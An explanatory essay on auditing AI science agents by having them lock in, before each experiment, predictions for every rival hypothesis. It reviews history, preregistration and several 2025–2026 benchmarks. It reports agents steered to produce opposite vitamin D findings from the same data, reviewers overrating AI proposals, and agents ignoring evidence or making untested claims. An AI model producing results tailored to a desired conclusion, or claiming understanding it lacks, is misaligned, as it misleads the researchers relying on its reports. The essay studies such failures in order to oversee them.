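# Requiring AI systems to record what each rival hypothesis predicts before an experiment

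## What the audit requires and where the idea comes from

One way to check an AI system that proposes scientific experiments is to make it write down, before each experiment, what result to expect under each competing explanation. After the document is locked, a laboratory runs the experiment and an auditor scores the predictions against the result.

For example, a catalyzed reaction might start well but slow down sooner than it should, either because the product is sticking to the catalyst and blocking it or because the catalyst is dying. An AI system proposes running the reaction again with some finished product already in the flask. Before a chemist does so, the system must write one line for each explanation, stating the result it predicts. If the product blocks the catalyst, the new run should be slow from the first minute. If the catalyst is dying, the new run should start at its usual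 speed and fade on its usual schedule, since the added product does not affect fresh catalyst.

Chemists use this test, and either result can occur. In *Mechanistic Investigation of the Nickel-Catalyzed Transfer Hydrocyanation of Alkynes*, runs with and without added product overlapped, which pointed to catalyst deactivation. In *Surmounting Byproduct Inhibition in an Intermolecular Catalytic Asymmetric Alkene Bromoesterification Reaction*, the problem was a byproduct that inhibited the reaction.

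### The steps, and the words for them

The audit runs in this order:

1. The system names the rival hypotheses: two or more explanations of the same phenomenon that cannot all be right.
2. It describes the experiment in enough detail for someone else to carry it out, including what they will measure.
3. For each rival, it writes down what the measurement will show if that rival is true. The resulting document is the prediction record.
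4. Someone other than the system fixes the record, so that nobody can change it later.
5. A laboratory, or a simulator, runs the experiment as described.
6. The auditor scores the record against the outcome.

A hypothesis here is a proposed explanation definite enough to have consequences. An example is "the catalyst is dying," which concerns something in the flask that nobody sees directly. A prediction, such as "the new run will start at its usual speed," concerns an instrument reading. Deriving a prediction from a hypothesis takes reasoning and usually auxiliary assumptions, which are other things that must hold for the prediction to follow, such as a pure sample of product or a working thermometer. Much of what an auditor can learn about the system comes from examining this reasoning and these assumptions.

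Few hypotheses guarantee a result, so the record uses probabilities. A blocked catalyst, for example, makes a slow start very probable, but a clumsy measurement could still show a normal one. The probability of an outcome if a hypothesis is true is called the likelihood. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the observed outcome under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another, and it measures how strongly the outcome favours the first hypothesis over the second. A likelihood differs from the probability that the hypothesis is true. A normal start would be very probable if a colleague had secretly added extra catalyst to the flask, but that alone is not a reason to believe that a colleague did so.

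### Predicting a result and explaining it afterwards

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) tells a possibly apocryphal story about a chemistry professor who tells his class that the bond between carbon and chlorine is longer in one compound than in another, and explains why. A student objects that the table lists it as shorter. The professor says that is still easy to understand and gives a different reason. Each reason might be sound chemistry, but he would have had an explanation whatever the table showed.

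In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues call this activity postdiction, because the researcher has the data before finding an explanation for them. They accept it as a source of new ideas but object when people mistake it for prediction. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result more foreseeable once one knows it, makes that mistake easy, and vague predictions make it easier still. In one of their examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, looks at five health outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the most relevant.

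The same difficulty arises in careful work. In *Discovery of a simple iron catalyst reveals the intimate steps*, Stroek and Albrecht (2022) studied an iron catalyst that slowed down much as described above. They suspected that the product was causing the slowdown, so they added some of it at the start of some runs and a quarter of the way through others, but saw no significant effect on the rate. They therefore attributed the slowdown to the catalyst decomposing, and a loose fragment of the catalyst in the mixture supported this explanation. But when they heated the catalyst with product before adding any starting material, it barely worked. Perhaps the product helps to destroy the catalyst, which is a third hypothesis outside the original pair.

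The third hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the first test. If the product destroys the catalyst, adding product at the start should have made the run fade sooner. One could reply that the starting material, which was absent during the heating, protects the catalyst by occupying it. That may well be right, but the explanation is easy to think of once both results are in, and it would need its own experiment. If someone had written down the hypothesis's prediction before the first test, either the prediction would have mentioned the protection or the result would have counted against the hypothesis.

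The third hypothesis is not unusual either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had AI agents choose experiments to distinguish 20 catalytic mechanisms, and their list has separate entries for a catalyst that deactivates on its own and one that the product deactivates.

### Origins

People have long wanted experiments that decide between explanations. In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon called them Instances of the Fingerpost, after the signposts that stand where roads part. In one example, he considered whether the tides move the sea back and forth, like water in a shaken basin, or make it rise and fall in place, like boiling water. He reasoned that if the sea moved back and forth, one shore would have high tide while the other had low tide. Observers had reported that high tide came at the same hours in Florida and on the coasts of Spain and Africa, which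 seems to rule out the first explanation.

Bacon did not accept that verdict, because he saw that the prediction did not follow from the basin hypothesis. Water pushing into the Atlantic from another ocean would raise both shores together, as a river rises on both banks at once. The hypothesis required only an ebb somewhere, so he suggested asking the inhabitants of Panama and Lima about the tides in the Pacific. He kept the observation and corrected the prediction. Anyone who audits a prediction record will meet the same ambiguity, since a failed prediction may mean that the hypothesis is false or that the record misstates what a true hypothesis implies.

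Bacon's test of weight is less complete. He proposed carrying a weight-driven clock up a high steeple and comparing it with a spring-driven clock left below, to find out whether the earth attracts heavy bodies or they tend downward by their own nature. If the earth attracts them, the clock on the steeple should run more slowly. He did not say how much more slowly, or what the rival hypothesis predicts, though the reader can infer that it predicts no change. By modern calculation, a climb of a hundred metres reduces weight by about three parts in 100,000, which is far too little for a clock of his day to show, so a clock that kept its pace would not have settled the question.

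Bacon says little about where rival hypotheses come from or why an investigator should take more than one of them seriously. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin addressed both questions in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, an 1889 lecture that *Science* printed the following year. He worried that a person who thinks of an explanation grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, notices the facts that suit it, and ends up with what he called a ruling theory. His remedy was to develop a family of hypotheses at once, so that the investigator, as parent to all of them, could not favour one. He also expected the hypotheses to sharpen each other, since each suggests its own tests.

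He thought the true explanation often combines several causes. In his view, river valleys, glaciers and a sagging of the earth's crust had all helped to make the basins of the Great Lakes. The rival hypotheses in a prediction record have to exclude one another, so when causes can act together, the record needs a separate line for "both", as the iron catalyst suggests. He also considered it a drawback of his method that nobody can express several lines of thought in words at once. A prediction record avoids this problem by listing them one under another, each ending with a prediction for the same measurement.

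Platt combined Bacon's idea of an experiment whose possible outcomes each exclude something with Chamberlin's habit of holding several hypotheses, which Platt thought would turn disputes between scientists into disputes between ideas. In his method, strong inference, a scientist devises alternative hypotheses and then an experiment whose outcomes will, as nearly as possible, exclude one or more of them. The scientist carries out the experiment cleanly and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. His neatest example is benzene. If the bonds in the ring alternate, there should be five versions of the molecule with two substituents, and if the bonds are all alike, there should be three. Both predictions were fixed before chemists counted the versions and found three.

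Platt wanted scientists to write the alternative hypotheses, and the experiments that would decide between them, in a permanent notebook every day. He complained that they instead wrote papers that made it look as if they had had both in mind all along. He also recommended asking of any experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" Recording predictions requires an answer to that question, but the audit's standard is looser than Platt's. He looked for outright exclusion, whereas under the audit a hypothesis may make an outcome improbable without ruling it out.

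His essay is weak as history. He argues from success stories, mostly in molecular biology and high-energy physics, with no comparison group, and later critics accused him of idealising those fields. Writing down the alternatives first can be useful even if it explains less of molecular biology's success than he believed.

### How it differs from ordinary preregistration

Preregistration is the current scientific practice most similar to the audit. A researcher commits to the steps of an analysis before knowing the results, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry, such as a public registry of clinical trials in medicine or the Open Science Framework, which psychologists often use. The evidence that this helps is suggestive. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of clinical trials in which the rate of positive results fell sharply once researchers had to register their primary outcomes,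 but they conceded that no experiment had yet proved that preregistration improves reproducibility.

An ordinary preregistration usually commits the researcher to one hypothesis and one analysis plan. The standard statistical test compares the researcher's hypothesis, that some relationship exists, with a null hypothesis that there is none. Such a test can show that a treatment works, but the result won't distinguish between three theories of why it works if all three predicted it. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects the method of multiple hypotheses to a dispute within statistics between this style of testing and model selection, which compares several candidate models using the same data.

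The audit requires a recorded prediction for every rival hypothesis. Without one, a hypothesis can be made to fit any result, as the professor's theory of bonds was. The record must also contain an analysis plan, because a choice about how to read the speed of a reaction can change the outcome.

The other difference is that a main purpose of the audit is to test how well the AI system understands what each hypothesis implies. Preregistration protects a finding against a researcher's freedom to choose the analysis after seeing the data. It leaves reviewers and readers to judge whether the hypothesis implied the registered prediction, and the researcher is not scored on it.

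### Two questions to keep apart

An auditor can use the finished record to judge which hypothesis the outcome favours and whether the system understands its hypotheses, in the sense that it can work out what each one predicts.

The two questions need separate scores, because the answer to the first is only as good as the reasoning that the second is about. Suppose the system swaps its predictions, writing that a blocked catalyst would start at normal speed and a dying one slowly. If the run then starts at normal speed, the record as written favours blocking, but any competent chemist would conclude that the catalyst is dying.

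The opposite error is to treat every failed prediction as a mistake by the system. If the catalyst is dying rather than blocked, the prediction for blocking should fail, even though the system correctly stated what a blocked catalyst would do. Taking off marks for this would penalise the system for describing the rivals honestly. The outcome directly tests the prediction for the true hypothesis, if it is on the list, and the system's overall forecast, which weights each hypothesis's prediction by the probability the system gives that hypothesis. To check the other predictions, the auditor needs another method, such as simulating each rival or asking an expert to derive its prediction independently.

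Kuroki and colleagues used separate methods for the two questions. After each simulated experiment, a program fitted all 20 mechanisms to the accumulated data and scored each one based on its likelihood, regardless of how well the agent had reasoned. Language models judged the reasoning by grading what the agents wrote. In one pair of answers about the same reaction, both had narrowed the candidates to the same few mechanisms. One answer proposed limiting the starting material and predicted that the reaction would slow or stall under one mechanism and keep going under two others. The other proposed adding product, with little more explanation than that this might matter under one mechanism and not under another. The graders saw only the text, not how informative either experiment turned out to be, and they marked the second answer lower for both its experiment and its predictions.

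## What recorded predictions add to judging the proposal

Proposal-only judging is an alternative to the audit that takes less work. Someone rates an experiment from its description, with no outcome to check the rating against. Grant panels and the language models that researchers now use as graders both work this way.

A competent reader can tell from a proposal whether a chemist could follow the instructions, whether specialists would take the rival hypotheses seriously, and whether the measurement is relevant to those hypotheses. If the system in the catalyst example had proposed repeating the original run, any chemist would have seen that both explanations predict the same slowdown.

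A reader usually cannot tell whether the experiment will separate the rivals in practice, because that depends on quantities nobody knows yet. Suppose the product blocks the catalyst, but so weakly that the added amount slows the start of the reaction by 3 percent, while identical runs differ by 5 percent. The chemist would then learn almost nothing from one run, yet the proposal would be worded the same if the slowdown were 50 percent. In a prediction record, the system has to give probabilities for the possible readings, which commits it to a view of how large the effect is, and the run tests that view.

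### How judgments of proposals hold up

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, describe peer review of observational studies as a plausibility filter. Reviewers ask whether the story is coherent, the methods acceptable and the contribution new. To show how little this filter can exclude, they gave two AI agents data from the same American health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both succeeded by making choices about samples and statistical adjustments that an epidemiologist could defend.

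The two results conflict less than they appear to. The first agent estimated that the depression score falls by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, or 0.0045 per unit, which is inside the second agent's 95% interval (from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060). But a reviewer who saw only one write-up would have reached a definite conclusion, with no reason to suspect that the opposite one was just as easy to produce. Fa and Culjak argue that only new experiments designed to discriminate between explanations can fix this, not further analysis of the same data.

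Reviewers have also rated AI proposals lower after researchers carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas from either human experts or a language model, then compared reviewers' scores for the same ideas before and after execution. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

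*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks the study down into its steps, reports that the overall score fell after execution by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 as proposals and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 after execution, though the final difference was not statistically significant. The average effectiveness score for human ideas barely changed, so the reviewers had overrated the AI proposals in particular. One reason is that reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project can see.

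The study is good evidence that ratings of AI proposals can mislead. But nobody in it recorded what rival hypotheses predicted, so it doesn't show whether such a record would have corrected the ratings. The ideas in the study also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may produce better ones.

### Comparing how an experiment reads with what it reveals

The benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues measures both the quality of the written reasoning and the usefulness of the experiments. It contains 200 simulated reactions built from the 20 catalytic mechanisms. In each of five rounds, an AI agent chooses how much starting material, catalyst and product to put in the flask. The simulator runs the reaction and takes six noisy sets of readings. The fitting program then rescores the mechanisms, and the agent receives the fit scores but not the readings.

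Accuracy is the share of reactions for which the true mechanism has the best fit after the last round. The agent's own opinion about the mechanism does not affect it. High accuracy means the agent chose experiments whose data let the fitting program identify the true mechanism.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ten models, at 61.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 52.0%. Spreading five experiments evenly over the available conditions, without looking at any results, scored 46.5%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same as that, and the other five models scored lower. The best method overall was a program that simulated the candidate mechanisms under 100 possible conditions and picked the condition expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

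To find out where the weaker models went wrong, Kuroki and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade 1,200 traces, meaning the reasoning that the agents wrote down before each experiment. Neither model's grades counted for its own traces. The graders gave 0, 1 or 2 for each of four steps:

| Step | What earns 1 | What earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | The agent names some of the best-fitting mechanisms but omits or misranks others | The agent's list matches the fit scores |
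| Hypothesis discrimination | The agent gives broad differences, such as activation against deactivation | The agent names the reaction step or state of the catalyst that differs |
| Experiment design | The experiment is loosely related to that difference | The experiment targets it directly |
| Predictive reasoning | The prediction is vague, such as "should increase rate" | The agent predicts distinct, observable results for specific mechanisms |

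Nearly all the models tracked the leading mechanisms, and most could explain how those mechanisms differ. The weaker models lost marks on designing an experiment based on those differences and predicting its results.

The two answers described at the end of the previous section illustrate this. Both concern a reaction whose true mechanism is M6, in which the catalyst must first change irreversibly into an active form. Three other mechanisms were still under consideration. In M8, the same change is reversible and releases a small molecule called a ligand. In M7, the catalyst has to pick up two molecules of starting material before it makes any product. In M3, catalyst molecules work in pairs.

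Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 0.15 units each of starting material and catalyst. With equal numbers of molecules of the two, the first binding step in M7 should use up most of the supply and leave little for the second, so the agent predicted that only M7 would stall. It received full marks on all four steps.

Mistral Large 3 correctly stated that M6 and M8 differ in whether the activation can reverse. It then proposed adding product to see whether the system would "reset" under M8. But M8 releases a ligand when the catalyst activates, and adding product does little to reverse the activation. The agent did not state what a chemist would see under M6 or M8, and it made no concrete prediction for M7 or M3. It earned 2 for each of the first two steps and 1 for each of the others.

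Those marks do not establish that Gemini's experiment was more informative, though most chemists would probably agree with them. Using so little starting material also leaves little to measure. The simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each concentration reading. If that figure uses the same scale as the starting amounts, as the published formula implies, even complete conversion would change a reading by only three standard deviations in Gemini's experiment, compared with twenty in Mistral's, which used 1.0 unit of starting material. The reading times are also spread logarithmically over six powers of ten, so on average only one of the six readings falls in the last nine-tenths of the run.

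Such data might reveal a complete stall but miss a moderate slowdown. The graders could not have known this, because the material they read included neither the noise nor the reading times. Even if the experiment worked perfectly, it would not distinguish M6 from M8, because the agent predicted the same result for both.

### What the grades are good for

Models with higher grades tended to be more accurate. Across the ten models, the average grade for experiment design had a rank correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly, and the average grade for predictive reasoning had a correlation of 0.74. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.62 to 1.00 and 0.22 to 0.96, because there are only ten models. A generally better model may both write better and choose better experiments without one causing the other, and Kuroki and colleagues do not claim a causal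 link.

They also checked the graders against two researchers with chemistry training, who scored 60 of the traces without knowing which model had written them. On predictive reasoning, the experts' rankings of the models correlated with the graders' at 0.86 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two experts. On experiment design, the correlations with the graders were 0.58 and 0.82, and the correlation between the experts was only 0.60. The intervals for the 0.58 and the 0.60 both include zero.

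Design was probably harder to agree on because a reader can tell from the text whether a prediction is specific, but has to guess whether an experiment will work. The experts had no outcomes either, so their agreement with the graders shows only that chemists and language models read the text in a similar way, not that either group could pick out the informative experiments.

Agreement was weaker for single traces than for averages over a model's traces, falling to 0.59 and 0.72 for predictive reasoning and to 0.41 and 0.54 for experiment design. A reader could reasonably use such grades as one input when choosing between two models, but should give them less weight when deciding whether to fund a particular experiment.

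### Asking for predictions without scoring them

Weak models might predict less vaguely if told to be specific. Kuroki and colleagues tried this with nine of the ten models, using new instructions that guided the agent through all four steps. For the exact conditions it proposed, the agent had to state contrasting results for each leading mechanism, explain how each result followed from the mechanism, and avoid phrases such as "the rate should change".

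The average grade for predictive reasoning rose for all nine models. Grades for experiment design changed less and did not always rise. Accuracy changed by between -5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and every model's 95% interval included zero. Seven of the nine changes were negative, and the average was about -2 points. The intervals typically extended about eight points either way, so the instructions could have modestly improved or reduced accuracy. The better-written predictions did not clearly improve the experiments.

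The grades may also have become a less useful guide to quality. Under the new instructions, the correlation between predictive reasoning and accuracy was 0.59, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.74 before. The intervals overlap too much to establish a decline. A decline would make sense, though, because stating sharp predictions is a better sign of a capable model when only some models do it than when all are instructed to.

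This result counts against asking for predictions and grading how good they sound, but not against the audit itself, because nobody compared the predictions with the outcomes. An agent might write that M7 would cause an early stall, receive full marks, and be wrong about what M7 implies under those conditions. The agents could not discover such mistakes themselves, because they saw only fit scores and not whether a reaction had stalled.

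An auditor could have caught wrong predictions with tools already in the benchmark. The fitting program had estimated rate constants for every mechanism, and the simulator could have run each one under the proposed conditions. If the simulated reaction under M7, with its best-fitting constants, still ran to completion with 0.15 units of starting material, then the prediction for M7 was wrong, however precise its wording. The auditor could establish this even though M7 itself was false.

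High accuracy is also weak evidence that an agent understands the hypotheses. In another test, Kuroki and colleagues hid the definitions of the mechanisms and identified them only as M1 to M20, so the agents could not work out what each one predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed, going from 61.0% to 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have switched to exploring the conditions more broadly and relying on the fit scores. An agent can therefore choose useful experiments without deriving any predictions from the hypotheses. Checking its recorded predictions one by one tests its understanding directly.

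### When agents pass over their own results

An unaided agent may also fail to notice that a result matters. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, on tasks ranging from setting up molecular simulations to identifying the ions in an unknown sample. They used a language model to label each step of the agents' reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief.

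In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a piece of evidence that it did not use. In 53%, it made a claim without designing an experiment to test it. The agent revised a belief because a result refuted it in only 26% of the traces. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, it ignored evidence somewhat less often (60%) but made untested claims more often (63%).

The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which no refuting result turned up, so the agents did not necessarily ignore a refutation in the other 74%. The labels also depend on what an agent wrote down, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned them, was one of the three models tested. The other two were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is several generations behind current systems, so the percentages may well be lower today.

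The agents in the kinetics benchmark kept up with the evidence almost perfectly, but the fitting program had already turned that evidence into a score for every hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues instead gave their agents raw observations, and the agents had to work out which hypotheses those affected. A prediction record does some of that work in advance. If the agent has written that the flask will turn blue under one hypothesis and stay clear under another, an auditor or anyone else who sees the flask can tell which prediction failed, even if the agent doesn't notice.

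### Whether checking predictions improves discovery

It is a separate question whether an agent that has to state and check predictions will discover more. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that agents can be improved much by changing the scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither was built around stating predictions.

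*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in an invented world with five work areas. A theory taught at the start fits the first cases perfectly and then fails everywhere, and the agent has 200 actions to find out why. It can make 18 findings along the way, and each counts only if the agent has produced the evidence and stated what follows from it.

Under the falsification scaffold, the agent works with a list of rival hypotheses, each with a concrete next step and a predicted result, worded so that a different result would refute the hypothesis. Before the agent acts, a separate call to the model checks whether the log already contains the answer and which hypotheses the step would distinguish. If the step would distinguish none, the call suggests a better one. The agent then chooses its own action. Afterwards, another call marks every hypothesis whose prediction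 the result contradicted, and a hypothesis is removed from the list after its second contradiction.

This scaffold resembles the audit, though the same model writes the predictions, without probabilities, and decides whether they failed. In trials with five models, it clearly changed what the agents did but hardly affected how much they discovered. Agents never intervened in 18 of 39 episodes without the scaffold, compared with 5 of 39 with it. The scaffold led to 0.26 more findings on average (interval -0.03 to 0.56). Having the model periodically rewrite a summary of its own views led to 0.23 more, with about a twentieth of the extra calls.

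The most likely reason is that the world was designed so that its true explanation involves a hidden entity, which appears neither in the taught theory nor on any instrument. Among the eleven models that played without extra scaffolds, agents that had to find the explanation for themselves often gave up the taught theory, but none proposed the hidden entity. Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made about twice as many findings when they ran in their developers' own software, but they did not propose it either. Comparing explanations with results can rule out false ones, but it will not lead to the true one if nobody has proposed it.

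The study also contains a recorded prediction in the audit's sense. Near the end of each episode, the agent must commit to a prediction of three instrument readings for an intervention it has not seen. In half of the conditions, Li and colleagues gave the agents a document that explained the hidden law in words. In their notes, those agents stated an average of 2.22 of its 3 main ideas, and a judge who read only the notes might have credited them with understanding the world. Yet no system got all three readings right within 200 actions, with or without the document. Part of the difficulty was that the document left out the numbers, which the agents had to measure for themselves, but they still found it much easier to restate the theory than to predict from it.

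In one episode without the document, Claude Fable 5.1 got two readings exactly right and missed the third by one, though it had listed the true value in its notes as a risk. It scored two out of three because it had committed to a single number, although someone reading the notes afterwards might be inclined to give it the third point.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its scaffold, Epistemic Compass, requires each hypothesis to be a small program that computes a result for any experiment. After every new experiment, software reruns all the hypotheses on all the data so far and labels each observation as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The model then updates its confidence in each hypothesis. When the agent first submits an answer, it must review the whole history before confirming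 it.

The scaffold improved the main measure of success in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found the correct law 60.9% of the time with the scaffold and 46.6% with a basic loop. It identified conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 9.5% of attempts, down from 15.7%. When Yu and colleagues removed confidence updating, accuracy on a set of enzyme reactions dropped from 79.0% to 67.9%.

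Although the study has "audited" in its title, it does not require the agent to state what it expects before an experiment runs, and the agent can write a new hypothesis to fit data it already has. The benchmarks' scoring protects the results from that kind of hindsight by testing the submitted law on new cases or comparing it with the true one. The study supports a narrower claim, still useful to an auditor, that agents do better when software compares the hypotheses with the data and shows the agents any conflicts.

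Yu and colleagues also ran a method called Popper, which designs tests to refute the agent's current hypothesis before the agent submits an answer. On the enzyme reactions, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 64.2% to 75.3% but lowered that of the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash from 87.7% to 70.4%. Popper tests one hypothesis at a time, so the agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but not which rival does better. That might explain the uneven results, though the experiments do not isolate this factor.

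None of these studies tried the whole procedure, in which an outsider locks the record and then scores the probabilities recorded for every rival hypothesis. So there is little basis yet for promising that the audit will make an AI system discover more. The better reason to use it is that it gives the auditor evidence about the system that a proposal cannot provide.

### Costs, and research the audit does not fit

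The computing costs little. In the kinetics benchmark, grading cost about ten cents a trace, and fitting all 20 mechanisms took roughly 20 minutes of processor time per experiment. Fa and Culjak argue that because agents have made analysis almost free, attempts to refute an analysis are almost free too, so researchers have little excuse for omitting them. That is true for reanalysing data, but a laboratory experiment costs as much as it did before, and so does paying a specialist to check what each rival predicts when no simulator exists.

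The audit also causes delay, because the experiment cannot start until someone has locked the record. An extra afternoon hardly matters for a clinical trial that runs for months. In an automated laboratory, where each experiment depends on the previous result, waiting for a person to approve each record could take longer than the experiment itself. Software can lock the records in such cases, and the auditor can reserve expert review for experiments that are expensive or that will support an important claim.

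Running an experiment is sometimes easier than recording what each hypothesis predicts. Fa and Culjak point out that a coding agent can run its program and see at once whether it passes the tests. Writing down rival predictions for every run would slow the work and add little, unless the goal is to find out whether the agent understands the program.

The audit is of no use when researchers aren't trying to choose between explanations. A chemist who wants the highest yield may be happy with whichever conditions work. Much exploratory research also has no rival hypotheses yet. Someone who measures a new catalyst at ten temperatures may have no explanation in mind. If the system must record predictions anyway, it will probably invent a weak rival to its preferred hypothesis just to reject it, and the record will look rigorous without testing anything.

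It is better to let the system label such an experiment as exploratory and run it without recording predictions, provided nobody later presents the outcome as a successful prediction. If the catalyst works best at 60 degrees and loses activity above that, the chemist can look for explanations, and the audit can begin with the experiment that tests them.

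## Writing the prediction record and checking that the predictions differ

A stranger should be able to run the experiment from the record and classify the result without asking the system what it meant. For the catalyst example, a complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Two runs on the same day at 60 °C, with the same amounts of starting material, catalyst and solvent. One flask also contains half as much product as starting material. |
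| Quantity measured | Initial rate: how fast starting material disappears over the first 5% of the reaction. The result is the rate with added product as a percentage of the rate without it. |
| Possible outcomes | Falls (below 90%), unchanged (90% to 110%), rises (above 110%) |
| Prediction if the product blocks the catalyst (product inhibition) | Falls 0.80, unchanged 0.15, rises 0.05 |
| Prediction if the catalyst is dying (catalyst death) | Falls 0.10, unchanged 0.80, rises 0.10 |
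| System's probability for each rival | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| None of these hypotheses | 0 here, to keep the arithmetic short |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The added product contains nothing that harms the catalyst. The reaction does not run backwards to any important extent. |
| The run is void if | The temperature leaves the range 59 to 61 °C, or the run without added product differs by more than 15% from earlier identical runs. |

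The predictions depend on details of the procedure and the measurement. Even if product strongly blocks the catalyst, adding only a trace would barely slow the starting rate. If the chemist averaged the rate over the first hour, the two runs would look more alike, because the run without added product would have made plenty of its own by then. The record's probabilities have no definite meaning unless it specifies details such as how much product to add and when to measure the rate.

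Every possible reading has to belong to exactly one outcome, so the word "falls" needs a cutoff. Without one, somebody could call a reading of 94% a slight fall or no real change, depending on which hypothesis they preferred. The change that counts as a fall or a rise should also be larger than the usual difference between identical runs, or noise alone will often produce one.

Software can check part of the record before anyone reads it. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) includes instructions that require a model to give a probability for each explanation it considered. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 within 0.001, and the explanations' names must exactly match the model's own list. The same checks work for the outcome probabilities under each rival hypothesis. They catch a missing outcome or a renamed hypothesis, but not a wrong probability.

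### Assumptions and void runs

Suppose the added product contains a little acid that poisons the catalyst. The run would then start slowly even if the product itself doesn't block the catalyst. If the laboratory can test the sample beforehand, the record should say that an impure sample voids the run. Otherwise, the probabilities have to allow for impurity, which is one reason to give a fall in rate a probability of 0.10 rather than 0 under catalyst death. A reaction that can run backwards causes a similar problem, because added product would slow the net rate under either hypothesis.

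The reading itself should never void a run, because a condition such as "the rate is implausibly high" would let anyone who dislikes a result discard it.

### Probabilities for the hypotheses

The system also states how probable it considers each rival, which the auditor needs to work out the overall forecast. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry for agents doing materials research. It records each hypothesis's statement, origin, status and current probability according to the agent, and keeps a permanent log of every change. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

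Such a registry makes an agent's changes of mind easy to follow, but an audit also needs the probability of each outcome under each hypothesis. In one of their examples, evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. That change is correct only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. An auditor cannot tell from the two logged probabilities whether the agent would have agreed to that ratio before seeing the evidence.

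In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiments on three research questions, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up as supported. They suggest that these hypotheses may have deserved their high starting probabilities, or that the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Outcome probabilities written down in advance would help a reader decide which explanation is right, by showing whether any result could have counted heavily against the favoured hypothesis.

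The probabilities for the rivals and for "none of these hypotheses" must add up to 1. Giving "none of these hypotheses" a probability of 0, as in the example, amounts to claiming certainty that one of the two explanations is right. The iron catalyst is a reason to avoid such certainty, because its product may have helped to destroy it. "None of these hypotheses" also needs its own prediction, or the auditor cannot include it in the overall forecast. A simple convention is to give each outcome equal probability, because an unknown mechanism could produce any of them.

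Statisticians ran into the same problem with rival mathematical models. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, review several decades of methods for telling such models apart, many of which only rank the models. A ranking always keeps the least inaccurate model, even if it is a bad one. In 1983, Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed testing each model separately, by checking whether its errors are larger than measurement noise can explain. If every model fails, the investigator knows to look for a new one.

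### Direction, interval or full distribution

The simplest prediction is a direction, such as "the rate will fall". An auditor can mark it right or wrong but cannot tell whether the system was 55% or 99% sure, and cannot calculate a likelihood ratio. The catalyst record solves this by attaching a probability to each direction.

An interval prediction also gives the size of the expected effect. The system might write that there is an 80% chance a blocked catalyst starts at 37% to 101% of its usual rate, and an 80% chance a dying one starts at 90% to 110%. Over many records, the auditor can check whether such intervals contain the result about 80% of the time, and can prefer a system whose intervals are narrower. But a reading of 95% falls inside both intervals, and the auditor can't tell from the record which hypothesis it favours.

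A full distribution gives a probability density for every possible reading. For catalyst death, it could be a bell curve centred on 100% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and for product inhibition, one centred on 69% with a standard deviation of 25 points. These curves reproduce the intervals above and the probabilities in the table. The inhibition curve is much wider because that hypothesis doesn't specify how tightly the product binds. In the methods that Olofsson and colleagues review, the spread of each model's prediction likewise combines measurement noise with uncertainty about the model's constants.

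The form of the record can change which hypothesis a reading favors. The three-outcome record counts a reading of 89% as a fall, just like a reading of 40%, and a fall is eight times as probable under inhibition as under death. According to the curves, however, 89% is 1.6 times as probable under death as under inhibition, because the curve for death is concentrated near 100%, while the curve for inhibition is spread over a wide range of lower rates.

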